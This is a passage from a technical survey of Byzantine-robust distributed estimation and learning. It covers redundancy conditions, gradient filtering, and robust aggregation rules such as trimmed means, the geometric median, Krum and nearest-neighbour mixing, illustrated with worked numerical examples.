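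Fewest-liars decoding recovers all the safe combinations. Candidates that tie for the fewest false reports may differ in the rest of μ, but they all give the same, correct values for the safe part. Identifying the safe combinations is harder. The general procedure checks every group of n − 2q agents, and Halder and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard.

In one network example, a single false path report leaves the delays of links 3 and 5 safe, along with the sum of the delays on links 4, 6 and 7. An administrator could trust that sum without knowing the delay on each of the three links. If two reports are false, no delay or sum of delays is safe.

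The way measurements are distributed matters as much as their number. If the measurement matrix consists of independent normal random numbers, then with probability 1 no part of the signal is recoverable once q exceeds (n − d)/2, the limit for full recovery. Halder and colleagues also consider 3,600 measurements, each of a randomly chosen component of a 512-component signal. A component is safe against q false reports only if more than 2q measurements cover it. The average component has seven, and in their simulation only one component was safe against eight false reports. None was safe against nine, which is 0.25% of the measurements.

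These results apply to fewest-liars decoding, which is impractical for large problems. Roy and colleagues give a corresponding condition for ℓ1 decoding. The condition divides μ into a part to be recovered and a part that may be lost. For every change that affects the first part, whatever happens to the second, the honest side of the balance must exceed the other side by a positive margin.

One example has two unknowns, v₁ and v₂, and five agents. Three agents measure v₁, one measures v₁ − v₂ and one measures v₁ + v₂. If the true values are v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 1, the correct readings are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 3, but the last agent reports 13. ℓ1 decoding still gives v₁ = 2. It does not determine v₂, because every value from 1 to 11 gives the same total mismatch. The full balance condition fails here because only two agents' measurements depend on v₂.

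The proof covers decoding a single list of reports. It does not show that the round-by-round algorithm would find v₁ while a faulty agent kept disturbing v₂. Ganesh and colleagues outline a different kind of partial recovery for their online algorithm when some changes in the unknowns affect no reading. If the balance condition holds for all other changes, v converges to some point that fits every honest agent's readings. In the two-hub network without the equal-delay assumption, such a point could not separate the backbone's delay from that of the fourth computer's link.

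### When the gradient moves

All these convergence proofs concern a fixed μ. At a fixed x the gradient is also fixed, and v(x) takes the place of μ. The proof requires an honest agent's readings to be free from interference, which holds if only one agent can move at a time. If several move together, a faulty agent can also spoil honest agents' averages, and those agents would also have to count as faulty in the proof.

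Perturbation estimates add a small bias when the shift δ stays fixed. Ganesh and colleagues outline an extension to readings with a bounded bias. If the average of honest agent i is off by wᵢ in the long run, the squared-distance argument implies that v ends up within (2/γ) Σ |wᵢ| of the truth, the same bound as for decoding once.

A gradient is harder to estimate when it changes while the agents use it. For F(x) = x², moving from x = 1 to x = 0.5 reduces the slope from 2 to 1. If an agent has taken half its readings at each point, their average is 1.5, although the current slope is 1. The choice b(k) = 1/k weights all past readings equally, which suits a fixed mean but gives old readings too much weight when x moves.

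Paul, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates*, extend the approach to a moving gradient. In their algorithm, FAR-SIGN, the server sends an agent a point x and a direction Aᵢ, and the agent returns the slope of F in that direction. The server averages these slopes with a b(k) that favours recent ones, and moves x directly:

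x ← x − a(k) Aᵢᵀ sign(m(i)).

The method does not estimate the gradient separately. Since a(k) shrinks faster than b(k), x eventually moves slowly enough for the honest averages to keep up. The rest of the proof resembles the one for a fixed mean, but it tracks F instead of the squared distance. With z = ∇F(x), the balance condition ensures the honest agents' pushes downhill outweigh the faulty agents' pushes uphill. For smooth functions that grow without limit far from the origin, x approaches the set of points where the gradient is zero, even if F is not convex and some replies are based on old values of x.

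The guaranteed rates are slower than for a fixed mean. If agents can compute noisy gradients, the average size of the gradient over k rounds falls almost as fast as k^(−1/4), so a tenfold improvement takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds. If they can only measure F, with independent noise each time, the rate is close to k^(−1/6), and the same improvement takes about a million times as many rounds. The rate improves to nearly k^(−1/2) when both measurements in a pair have the same error, because the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

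Paul and colleagues tested FAR-SIGN by training a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, with 51 agents, 12 of them faulty. The neural network has 79,510 parameters, and each time the server picks an agent, that agent estimates 64 components of the gradient from function values. With no attack, FAR-SIGN reached 85% accuracy in 24 seconds, while the fastest competing method took 417 seconds. Under each of four attacks, its best accuracy was between 86.2% and 89.0%. The trimmed mean's accuracy fell to about 10% under two of the attacks, while the median was slightly more accurate than FAR-SIGN under one.

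Most of the gain is in computing time. The methods were similarly accurate for the same number of function evaluations, but the competitors had to build full gradients and wait for 25 groups of agents to report. The data were split at random, so all the agents had nearly the same function to minimise, which is close to the theory's assumption that their functions are identical.

FAR-SIGN does not solve the shared-function problem, in which only agent i can change xᵢ. Its server can request the slope in any direction from any agent, and a faulty agent cannot disturb an honest agent's measurement. In the shared-function form, a group optimising while estimating would have the averages, the decoded v and the inputs x all changing at once. A natural approach would be to give x the slowest steps, so that v could follow v(x) as the averages follow the slopes. The existing theorems handle only two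 of these three speeds.

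## Redundancy among agents with private cost functions

With private costs, a faulty agent can only send false reports, but the group no longer has the matrix A to check them against. Honest reports can now be related only through the costs fᵢ, which may have nothing in common.

### One set of reports, several right answers

Suppose four people live along a road at positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 and want to choose a meeting point x. At most one of them is faulty. Each person's cost is (x − aᵢ)², where aᵢ is their home's position, so the total cost is smallest at the mean of the four positions. Everyone reports a cost function to a trusted server, which has to minimise the total cost of the people who are not faulty.

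If all four people are honest, the right answer is 3. If the person at 9 invented that address, the right answer is 1, the mean of the other three. If the person at 0 is faulty instead, it is 4. The reports are the same in all three cases, so any fixed rule gives the same answer each time and is wrong in at least two cases.

Su and Vaidya therefore set a weaker goal. The output only has to minimise a weighted total,

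Σ αᵢ fᵢ(x), summed over the honest agents,

where the weights αᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. Equal weights would give the original goal, while a weight of zero means that an honest agent's cost has no influence. The aim is to give as many honest agents as possible a weight above zero. Su and Vaidya proved that if h agents are honest, no algorithm can guarantee this for more than h − q of them.

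An extreme case explains the limit. Suppose q people report a home at 1 and everyone else reports a home at 0. If the people at 1 are faulty, all the honest people live at 0, so the output has to be 0. If the people at 1 are honest, the reports are the same, so the output is still 0. A weighted total then has its minimum at 0 only if all q people at 1 have zero weight.

When x is a single number, Su and Vaidya's algorithms reach this limit. In one of them, every agent broadcasts the slope of its cost at the current x. The agents discard the q largest and q smallest slopes and take a step against the midpoint between the largest and smallest of the rest. In the road example, the remaining slopes are 2(x − 1) and 2(x − 2), so the midpoint is zero at x = 1.5. If the person at 9 is faulty, this is the best point for weights of 0, 1/2 and 1/2 on the people at 0, 1 and 2. If the person at 0 is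 faulty, it is the best point for weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 on the people at 1, 2 and 9.

The guaranteed weights can be small. Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization*, guarantee at least h − q honest agents a weight of 1/(2(h − q)) or more, so up to half of the total weight may go to a single agent. A simpler algorithm, in which agents exchange only their own best points and take the median, guarantees a non-zero weight to fewer honest agents. With 11 agents, three of them faulty, and q = 3, the number is three instead of five.

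Liu and colleagues know of no similar result for general costs with several unknowns. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* gives a different guarantee for costs that are never negative. The server finds the lowest possible total cost for every group of n − q agents, picks the group whose lowest total is smallest, and outputs a point where that group reaches it. At this point, at least h − q honest agents have a combined cost no higher than the lowest possible total for all the honest agents.

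This guarantee is weak. In the road example, the server picks the people at 0, 1 and 2 and outputs 1. If the person at 0 is faulty, the people at 1 and 2 have a combined cost of 1, far below the best honest total of 38, but the honest person at 9 has a cost of 64.

### When exact recovery is possible

Exact recovery requires 2q-redundancy, which means that every group of n − 2q honest agents has the same set of best solutions as all honest agents together. Any agent may be honest, so the condition applies to the true costs of all n agents.

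This requirement is strong when the costs are convex and differentiable and at least one agent may be faulty, because the shared minimizer x must then also minimize each honest agent's own cost. Take two groups of n − 2q honest agents that differ only in that one contains agent i and the other contains agent j. The gradients in each group sum to zero at x, so agents i and j have the same gradient there. This holds for every pair, so all honest agents have the same gradient at x. Since the gradients in each group sum to zero, that shared gradient is zero.

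If each person has one favourite meeting point, redundancy requires them all to have the same favourite. Redundancy is more useful when each person cares about only part of the decision. Suppose six people choose a point (x₁, x₂) on a map. Three of them have the cost (x₁ − 3)² and three have the cost (x₂ − 4)². Each person's cost is lowest along a whole line of points. But any four people include at least one of each kind, so their total cost is lowest only at (3, 4), and the group satisfies the redundancy condition for q = 1.

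*Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* proves that, for convex and differentiable costs, some method can always minimise the honest agents' total cost despite q faulty agents if and only if 2q-redundancy holds. The proof assumes that most agents are honest.

The proof of necessity assumes that some method always succeeds and that the server sees every reported cost function in full. If all n agents are honest, the method's output x minimises the total of their costs. The reports would look the same if agent i were faulty and had invented fᵢ, so x must also minimise the total without fᵢ. The gradients of both totals are zero at x, and subtracting one from the other gives ∇fᵢ(x) = 0. This holds for every i, so x minimises every agent's cost.

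Second, suppose that some group G of n − 2q agents has another best point y, which is not a best point for some agent outside G. Split the 2q agents outside G into two groups, K and L, of q agents each, with that agent in K. Now let the agents in L report costs that have their only minimum at y. Two explanations fit:

- The agents in L are faulty. The honest agents are those in G and K. They share the best point x, so their total is lowest only where each of their costs is lowest, which rules out y.
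- The agents in K are faulty. The honest agents are those in G and L, and only y minimises their total.

The method would have to output y in one case and a different point in the other, although the reports are identical. This is impossible, so no such y exists, and G has the same best points as the whole group. The same kind of ambiguity made the support condition necessary for linear measurements.

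Redundancy is sufficient because the server can search for a group T of n − q agents and a point x that minimises the total reported cost of every subgroup of n − 2q agents in T. Any n − q honest agents satisfy this condition at their shared minimiser, so the search always succeeds. Any such T contains at least n − 2q honest agents, and x minimises their total cost, so redundancy implies that x also minimises the total cost of all honest agents. This half of the proof does not require the costs to be convex.

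The search is slow because 20 agents with up to five faults give 15,504 possible groups T, each with 3,003 subgroups. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* also gives a shortcut. The server subtracts a constant from each reported cost so that its minimum is zero, then picks the group of n − q agents with the smallest possible total. An honest group can reach a total of zero, so the chosen group does too, and the point where it does so minimises every member's reported cost. At least n − 2q of the members are honest, so redundancy again makes the answer correct. The shortcut takes one minimisation for each of the 15,504 groups.

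### The same condition in linear regression

In linear regression, agent i holds a row Aᵢ and a reading yᵢ, and its cost is

fᵢ(x) = (yᵢ − Aᵢx)².

Here x replaces the unknown v from the earlier sections. Without noise, yᵢ = Aᵢx* for every honest agent, so the total cost of a group of honest agents is zero wherever Aᵢ(x − x*) = 0 for all its members. x* is the only such point if the group's rows determine the unknowns; otherwise, infinitely many points minimize the group's cost.

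If all the rows together determine x*, 2q-redundancy means that every set of n − 2q rows must also determine it. This is the support condition, and it gives the same limit of q ≤ (n − d)/2. Control engineers call the condition 2q-sparse observability.

The two conditions differ when all the rows together do not fully determine x. If every agent measures only x₁ + x₂, all groups have the same line of minimisers, and 2q-redundancy holds whenever a majority of agents are honest. The agents can then minimise the sum of the honest agents' costs exactly, but they cannot determine x₁ and x₂ separately.

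### Filtering gradients by length

The searches above require complete cost functions, which may be too large or too private to send. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression*, use only gradients. Round k of their method goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current point x(k) to all the agents.
2. Each honest agent replies with the gradient of its cost at x(k). Faulty agents can send any vector.
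3. The server sorts the n replies by length.
4. It either drops the q longest replies or shortens them to the length of the next longest, keeping their directions.
5. It adds up the resulting vectors and takes a small step in the opposite direction, keeping x within a bounded region known to contain the answer.

Dropping is called norm filtering or comparative gradient elimination, and shortening is called norm-cap filtering or comparative gradient clipping. Sorting adds little work because the time to filter the replies grows only as n(d + log n).

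Redundancy makes dropping the q longest replies work near the optimum x* because every honest gradient shrinks to zero there. If a false reply survives, the server must have dropped at least one honest reply that is at least as long. As x approaches x*, a faulty agent must therefore send shorter and shorter gradients or lose its influence. Without redundancy, the honest gradients cancel at the optimum but are not individually zero, so a false gradient of ordinary length can keep pushing x away.

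The remaining honest gradients also have to outweigh the false ones. Write z = x − x* for the current error, and ‖z‖ for its length. Let H be the fastest rate at which any honest gradient can change as x moves, and let c be the smallest curvature of the average cost of any n − 2q honest agents. Each surviving gradient has length at most H‖z‖. In the worst case, all q false gradients survive and the server drops q honest ones. The other n − 2q honest gradients pull x towards x* with a force of at least (n − 2q)c‖z‖, and the false ones push it away with a force of at most qH‖z‖. The honest side wins if

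q/n < 1/(2 + H/c).

Because H is at least c, the right-hand side is at most one third, whereas redundancy alone would allow any q below one half in the best case.

Part of the loss comes from using only the lengths of the gradients. Suppose five agents have the cost x² and x = 1, so the three honest agents report 2, while two faulty agents report −1.9. Dropping the two longest reports removes two honest ones and leaves a total of 2 − 3.8 = −1.8, which has the wrong sign. A median would give 2, and fewest-liars decoding would also succeed because the three honest reports agree.

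Shortening does better here. The third-longest reply also has length 2, so the server changes nothing and the total is 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, which has the right sign. Gupta and Vaidya state that shortening works if

q/n < 1/(2 + H/c − c/H),

but they postpone the proof. The advantage over dropping is large only when H and c are similar:

| H/c | Limit on the faulty share when dropping | Limit when shortening |
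|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 29% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 17.4% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 8.4% |

A large ratio is normal in regression because each agent's row carries information about only one direction. Gupta and Vaidya's example has six agents and two unknowns. Agents 1 and 4 hold the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) of A. Agent 2 holds (0.8, 0.5) and agent 3 holds (0.5, 0.8), while agent 5 has (−0.5, 0.8) and agent 6 has (−0.8, 0.5). Consecutive rows therefore point in directions roughly 30 degrees apart.

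For this matrix, H/c is about 3.9, so the limit for dropping is 17.0%. One faulty agent out of six is 16.7%, just under the limit. Any two rows determine both unknowns, so an exhaustive search could handle two faulty agents. ℓ1 decoding narrowly fails to handle two, because the balance condition requires a strict inequality and, in the direction z = (0, 1), the two largest entries of Az and the other four both add up to 1.8.

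Gupta and Vaidya simulated this example with a faulty agent that knew x* and all the honest gradients. In every round, it sent a vector in the most harmful direction, with the length of the second-longest honest gradient so that it would pass the filter. The estimate still converged to x*, whichever agent was faulty.

Gupta and Vaidya also prove that, with a suitable fixed step size, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. The six-agent example is so close to the limit that this guarantees only that the error halves about every 32,000 rounds. The simulation used larger, decreasing steps, and they plot only 50 rounds of it.

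If an agent's reply is late, the server can use that agent's previous gradient in the dropping filter. The estimate still converges under the same limit on q/n, as long as the delays of honest agents are bounded and the step sizes decrease.

*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) extends the idea to agents that take several descent steps on their own cost functions before reporting. This reduces communication, but the proof holds only if at most a quarter of the agents are faulty. If the honest gradients are noisy, part of the error bound grows with the noise and the number of faulty agents, and taking smaller steps or running more rounds does not remove it.

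### When the honest costs nearly agree

Exact redundancy rarely holds when measurements are noisy. If two honest sensors read 2.00 and 2.01, their costs have different minimizers. Liu and colleagues therefore define an approximate version, which requires that for every group of n − q agents and every subgroup of at least n − 2q of its members, the minimizers of the two groups' combined costs are at most ε apart. Setting ε = 0 gives the exact condition.

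Liu and colleagues proved two results that link this condition to recovery up to an error, in which the output has to lie near the best point of every group of n − q honest agents:

- No deterministic method can guarantee a distance of ε unless approximate redundancy holds with that ε.
- If approximate redundancy holds with ε, some method guarantees a distance of 2ε.

For the first result, suppose the best points of a group and one of its subgroups are more than ε apart. Faulty agents can invent cost functions so that they and the subgroup look like another possible honest group, whose best point is equally far from the subgroup's but on the opposite side. The best points of the two possible honest groups are then more than 2ε apart, so no output can be within ε of both.

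The method behind the second result scores every group T of n − q agents by the largest distance from T's best point to the best point of any subgroup of n − 2q members. The server outputs the best point of the group with the lowest score. An honest group scores at most ε, so the lowest-scoring group does too. The lowest-scoring group shares at least n − 2q members with any group of n − q honest agents. Its best point is within ε of the shared members' best point, which is within ε of the honest group's best point.

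In the road example, taking all four homes as true, ε is 17/6, or about 2.8. The largest gap is between the people at 0, 1 and 9, whose best point is 10/3, and the people at 0 and 1, whose best point is 0.5. The server would choose the people at 0, 1 and 2 and output 1. If the person at 0 turned faulty but kept reporting the same home, the server would still output 1, but the best point for the three honest people would be 4. The error of 3 is within the guaranteed 2ε, but it is a third of the length of the 9-unit road.

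This method also has to search through groups. Liu and colleagues show that gradient descent with the dropping filter ends up within a fixed multiple of ε instead. Let R be the ratio H/c, with c now measured over groups of n − q honest agents. If q/n is below 1/(1 + 2R), the final distance is at most

4qRε / [1 − (q/n)(1 + 2R)].

With ten agents, one of them faulty, and the most favourable ratio, R = 1, this is about 5.7ε.

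### A regression test with one faulty agent

Liu and colleagues tested the dropping filter on the same six rows, now with small errors in the readings. The true x is (1, 1), but the errors shift the best point for the five honest agents to (1.0780, 0.9825). The redundancy error ε is 0.0890.

Agent 1 was faulty. It reversed its true gradient in one test, and in the other it sent random vectors whose components had a standard deviation of 200. Liu and colleagues also tested the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, a robust average described in the next section. The table shows how far the output after 500 rounds was from the honest agents' best point.

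| Filter | Reversed gradient | Random gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the longest reply | 0.0239 | 0.0000472 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.0167 | 0.00151 |

All four errors are smaller than ε. The dropping filter easily removes the random vectors because they are nearly always much longer than the honest gradients. A reversed gradient has the same length as the true one, so it can pass the filter when x is far from the answer.

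The error of 0.0239 may be left over from earlier rounds rather than a lasting effect of the attack. At the honest agents' optimum, agent 1's reversed gradient, computed from the data, has a length of about 0.33, and no honest gradient is longer than 0.07. The filter would drop the false gradient there, so x would stay at that point.

The proven bounds do not cover this experiment. With R at about 2.8, the dropping filter's guarantee requires fewer than 15.1% of agents to be faulty, but here one in six (16.7%) is. The trimmed mean's guarantee requires any two honest gradients to be similar, but the rows here point in very different directions. The results suggest that the filters can work beyond their guarantees, but they come from only one matrix, one faulty agent and two attacks that do not use the honest gradients. Gupta and Vaidya simulated a more demanding attacker, although their data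 had no noise.

### Where redundancy comes from

Designers can create redundancy by placing enough sensors with overlapping views, or by giving several agents the same data. Redundancy can also arise from the structure of the problem. In the second part of their report, Su and Vaidya consider agents whose cost functions are weighted averages of the same few functions. If a single point minimizes all of those functions, the group can find it exactly.

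In machine learning, redundancy depends on how similar the agents' data are. If all agents draw examples from the same source, their expected costs are identical and 2q-redundancy holds. Liu and colleagues note that this is rare in practice, because agents usually have different data. Even with a common source, each agent holds a finite sample, so the costs it can compute differ a little from the others'.

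Gupta, Liu and Vaidya (2021), in *Redundancy in cost functions for Byzantine fault-tolerant federated learning*, point out that every group satisfies approximate redundancy for some ε, and contrast redundancy with diversity of data. An agent with unusual examples may have the data that would improve the model most, but it also increases ε. A filter may be unable to distinguish its gradients from those of a faulty agent.

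Whether the agents can verify redundancy depends on what they know independently of the reports. If A is public, as in the broadcast algorithm, anyone can check its rows before the first measurement, although the check may take too long for a large matrix. If each agent holds its own row or data set, a faulty agent can lie about its row or data set as well.

Reported cost functions can disprove a claimed value of ε but cannot confirm it. If the claim is right and at most q agents are faulty, some group of n − q agents is entirely honest and scores at most ε. So if every group scores higher, either the claim is wrong or more than q agents are faulty. A low score is only weak evidence for the claim, because faulty agents can report costs that agree with those of a few honest agents. Even when every agent reports honestly, the lowest score in the road example is 0.5, far below the true ε of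 2.8.

A server that assumes redundancy may also mistake an honest agent for a faulty one. Suppose that three people report a home at 0 and one reports a home at 9. The person at 9 must be lying if redundancy holds, but may simply live further away if it does not. A server that receives only gradients at one point per round cannot run the test, because it cannot compute the groups' best points.

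## Robust averages of reported gradients

In most machine learning systems, the server receives one gradient from each agent in each round, rather than the agents' cost functions, and has to combine these gradients. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a result that a limited number of false inputs cannot move far. The dropping filter in the previous section is one such rule, and it works best when every honest gradient shrinks to zero at the optimum. The rules below instead return a vector near the middle of the reported gradients.

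### Medians and trimmed means

Suppose five agents report slopes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 100, and the last agent is faulty. The mean of the four honest reports is 1.05, but the mean of all five is 20.84. The median of all five is 1.1. The trimmed mean drops the q largest and q smallest reports and averages the rest. With q = 1, it averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which also gives 1.1. Neither the median nor the trimmed mean would change if the faulty agent reported a million instead of 100.

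Trimming discards some honest reports, but it keeps the result within the range of the honest reports. If a false report remains, the q reports dropped above it cannot all be false, because that would make q + 1 false reports and there are at most q. So some honest report is at least as high as the false one, and by the same argument some honest report is at least as low.

For gradients with d entries, the simplest approach is to apply the median or trimmed mean to each entry separately. These coordinate-wise rules are fast, but their results depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two honest agents report (4, 1) and (1, 4), and a faulty agent reports (0, 0). The honest mean is (2.5, 2.5), but the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean are both (1, 1). If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, the coordinate-wise median would equal the honest mean.

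### The geometric median

The geometric median does not depend on the axes. It is the point y that minimises the total distance to the reports,

Σ ‖y − gᵢ‖.

With a single unknown, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several unknowns, each report pulls y towards itself with a force of fixed size, much as each mismatch does in ℓ1 decoding. In the example above, the geometric median is about (1.63, 1.63), which is 1.2 from the honest mean, compared with 2.1 for the coordinate-wise median. If the faulty agent moved its report from (0, 0) to (−1000, −1000), the geometric median would not move, because the direction of the pull would be the same.

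Chen and colleagues use a bound on how far false reports can move it. Suppose a share α of the reports is arbitrary and the others all lie within a distance r of the true gradient. Measure everything from the true gradient, and let D be the length of the geometric median y. A report within r of the origin is at least ‖gᵢ‖ + D − 2r away from y, and any other report is at least ‖gᵢ‖ − D away. The total distance from y is therefore at least

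Σ ‖gᵢ‖ + (1 − α)n(D − 2r) − αnD.

Since y minimises the total, this cannot exceed Σ ‖gᵢ‖, the total distance from the origin. Rearranging gives

D ≤ 2(1 − α)r / (1 − 2α).

The limit is 2.7r if a fifth of the reports are arbitrary and 6r if two fifths are.

When the gradients are noisy, r can be large. Chen and colleagues reduce it with the median of means, which splits the agents into k groups, averages within each group and takes the geometric median of the k averages. One group gives the ordinary mean, and n groups give the plain geometric median. Each faulty agent can spoil a whole group's average, so k must be more than 2q. Larger groups reduce the noise more, but the faulty agents can then spoil a larger share of the groups. If 10 of 100 agents are faulty and the noise is independent, groups of two reduce r by a factor of √2 and groups of four halve it. In terms of the original r, the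 limit on D is 2.25r without grouping, about 1.9r with 50 groups of two, and 3r with 25 groups of four, because 10 of those 25 averages may be false. In Chen and colleagues' own error bound, using more groups tolerates more faulty agents but increases the error. They say this trade-off may come from their proof rather than from the problem itself.

Some systems weight the reports by the amount of data behind them. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) describes a geometric median weighted this way for hospitals that train a model together. If one hospital has more than half the total weight, the weighted geometric median is that hospital's report, so the method fails completely if that hospital is faulty.

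### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, returns one of the reports. It scores each report by adding up the squared distances to its n − q − 2 nearest other reports, and picks the one with the lowest score. Leaving out the more distant reports blocks the collusion described in the first section, where five honest agents reported 2 and two faulty ones reported −70 and −10. With n = 7 and q = 2, Krum counts three neighbours. The report of −10 scores 3 × 12² = 432 and each report of 2 scores zero, so Krum picks 2.

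On the five slopes from 0.9 to 100, the reports of 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the best score. Either is a good answer, but a single report has all the noise of one agent. Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring reports instead. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* uses n − q of them, which here gives the honest mean of 1.05. Bulyan, a stricter variant that needs at least 4q + 3 agents, selects n − 2q reports by applying Krum repeatedly, then takes their trimmed mean.

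### One guarantee for all the rules

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare these rules with a single number. Write R for the output of a rule. The rule has robustness coefficient κ if, for every set S of n − q reports with mean ḡ,

‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over S).

If S is the honest set, this means the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest reports. In the five-agent example, the median's squared error is 0.0025 and the honest variance is 0.0125, a ratio of 0.2.

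The condition covers every set S because the server cannot identify the set of honest agents. If the agent reporting 0.9 were the faulty one, the honest mean would be 25.8, and the median's squared error would be a third of the variance. No rule can guarantee a coefficient below ρ = q/(n − 2q), which is also 1/3 for these five agents.

| Rule | κ without constant factors | 1 faulty agent in 10 | 3 faulty agents in 10 |
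|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | ρ(1 + ρ) | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| Krum | 1 + ρ | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | (1 + ρ)² | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Lowest possible | ρ | 0.13 | 0.75 |

As faults become rarer, the trimmed mean's coefficient approaches zero, but the others stay near 1 because a median can differ from the mean even when every agent is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of honest reports that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum return +1 or −1 however many agents there are.

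The same thing happens in practice when data are unbalanced. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with no faulty agents, taking half of the examples from one class, a quarter from a second, and so on. Most gradients came from the first two classes, so the median-type rules and Krum returned gradients typical of those classes. The model learned those two classes but not the other eight.

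The coefficient carries over directly to gradient descent. Let F be the average of the honest costs, H the fastest rate at which its gradient can change, and G² an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients at any x. G measures heterogeneity. Allouah and colleagues prove that, with exact local gradients and a step size of 1/H, the best point found in T rounds satisfies

‖∇F‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4H[F(start) − min F]/T.

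The second term vanishes with more rounds. The first does not, so the descent may stop anywhere the gradient is shorter than 2G√κ.

### How false reports bias a step from inside the honest range

All of these rules limit the effect of an extreme report. False reports that look ordinary are a bigger problem because they can still bias the result. If the faulty agents keep skewing their reports the same way, the bias has the same direction in every round.

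Suppose there are many agents, a fifth of them faulty. The honest agents' readings of a slope have normal noise with standard deviation σ, and every faulty agent reports a value somewhat above the true slope. The half of all reports that lie below the median are then all honest, and they make up 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of the honest reports. The median is therefore at the 62.5th percentile of the honest readings, which is 0.32σ above the true slope. The false reports do not have to stand out, because one that is σ above the true slope is closer to it than about a third of the honest readings are.

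Noise from honest agents points in a different direction each round and mostly cancels over time, but this bias does not. If F(x) = x², the server's estimate of the slope is 2x + 0.32σ on average, and the descent settles around x = −0.16σ instead of 0. Running more rounds does not remove this error, and neither does adding agents if the faulty share stays the same.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that every rule that ignores the past has this weakness. If a method's output does not depend on which agent sent which report, then on some problem the method leaves F above its minimum by at least the order of (q/n)σ²/c, where c is the curvature of F. The server can do better only by tracking individual agents over several rounds, which requires the faulty agents to stay the same.

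### Momentum and variance reduction

The remedy for noise is the one that worked for decoding, which is to average each agent's readings before combining them. In machine learning this is called momentum. Each honest agent keeps a running average

mᵢ ← mᵢ + b(gᵢ − mᵢ)

of its own noisy gradients and sends mᵢ instead of gᵢ. The server applies a robust rule to these averages.

If x stays fixed, the variance of mᵢ settles at σ²b/(2 − b). With b = 0.1, the standard deviation falls to 0.23σ, and the bias in the example above falls from 0.32σ to 0.07σ. Because there is less noise, a faulty report that used to look ordinary becomes an outlier. A smaller b reduces the noise further but makes the averages lag behind as x moves. In convergence bounds, b therefore has to shrink along with the step size.

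Karimireddy and colleagues also use the past inside the rule itself. Their centred clipping starts from an anchor a, such as the previous round's result, and computes

a + (1/n) Σ clip(gᵢ − a),

where "clip" shortens any vector longer than a limit τ to length τ. No agent can move the result by more than τ/n from where a report equal to the anchor would leave it. With a = 1 and τ = 0.5, the five slopes give 1.14. The rule takes little computation, but it needs a sensible anchor and a sensible limit.

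Variance reduction is an alternative when each agent has a fixed data set. The agent occasionally computes its full gradient at some point w. In the rounds that follow, it picks a random example s and sends

∇fᵢ(x; s) − ∇fᵢ(w; s) + ∇fᵢ(w),

where ∇fᵢ(x; s) is the gradient from that one example. This is right on average, and its noise shrinks as x and w approach each other, because the first two terms then nearly cancel. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, note that a lasting error proportional to σ² is unavoidable for robust rules applied only to current noisy gradients, and that either momentum or variance reduction can remove it. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) combines the two and also compresses the messages.

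Gradient differences also help when only some agents take part in each round. If the server picks five of 20 agents at random and four of the 20 are faulty, faulty agents are a majority of those picked in about 3% of rounds, and no median is safe in those rounds. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves convergence for a method in which the server clips the differences between successive gradients. Differences from honest agents are small when x has moved only a little, so a tight limit leaves them intact and bounds the damage from a round with a faulty majority.

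### Bucketing and mixing

Averaging over time does not reduce the heterogeneity term 4κG² in the bound, because an honest agent with unusual data has an unusual gradient in every round. The server can reduce this term by averaging across agents before it applies the robust rule.

Bucketing does this at random. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi divide the reports into small random groups, average each group and pass the averages to an existing rule. The method resembles the median of means. With buckets of two, the variance of the honest inputs falls by about half on average, but the share of false inputs can double. If two of 20 agents are faulty, the factor that multiplies G² for the geometric median falls from (1 + 1/8)² = 1.27 to (1 + 1/3)²/2 = 0.89, again without constant factors. For the trimmed mean, the factor rises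 from 0.14 to 0.22 because it depends strongly on the faulty share.

Allouah and colleagues object that the reduction holds only on average over the random groupings, and that an unlucky grouping can be much worse. They propose a deterministic method, nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each report with the average of the n − q reports nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages.

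In the five-agent example, each honest report becomes (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2)/4 = 1.05. The report of 100 becomes 25.8, the average of 100 and the three nearest honest reports. The median of the mixed reports is 1.05, which is the honest mean. In general, mixing shrinks the honest variance by a factor of order q/n without moving the honest mean far. Any rule whose κ is bounded by a constant then gets a κ of order q/n, the best possible order. Medians and Krum therefore lose their main disadvantage in the table above. However, the server has to compare every pair of reports in every round.

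### Robust methods that need only function values

The rules so far assume agents can compute gradients and have the bandwidth to send them. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, often millions or billions. In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Zero-Order Optimization*, Neto, Bakshi and colleagues (2024) introduced CYBER-0, which replaces the gradient with a few perturbation estimates of each agent's private loss function.

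A round with p directions goes as follows:

1. The server and the agents use a shared random seed to generate the same p random directions z₁, …, z_p, each of length 1. They never have to send the directions.
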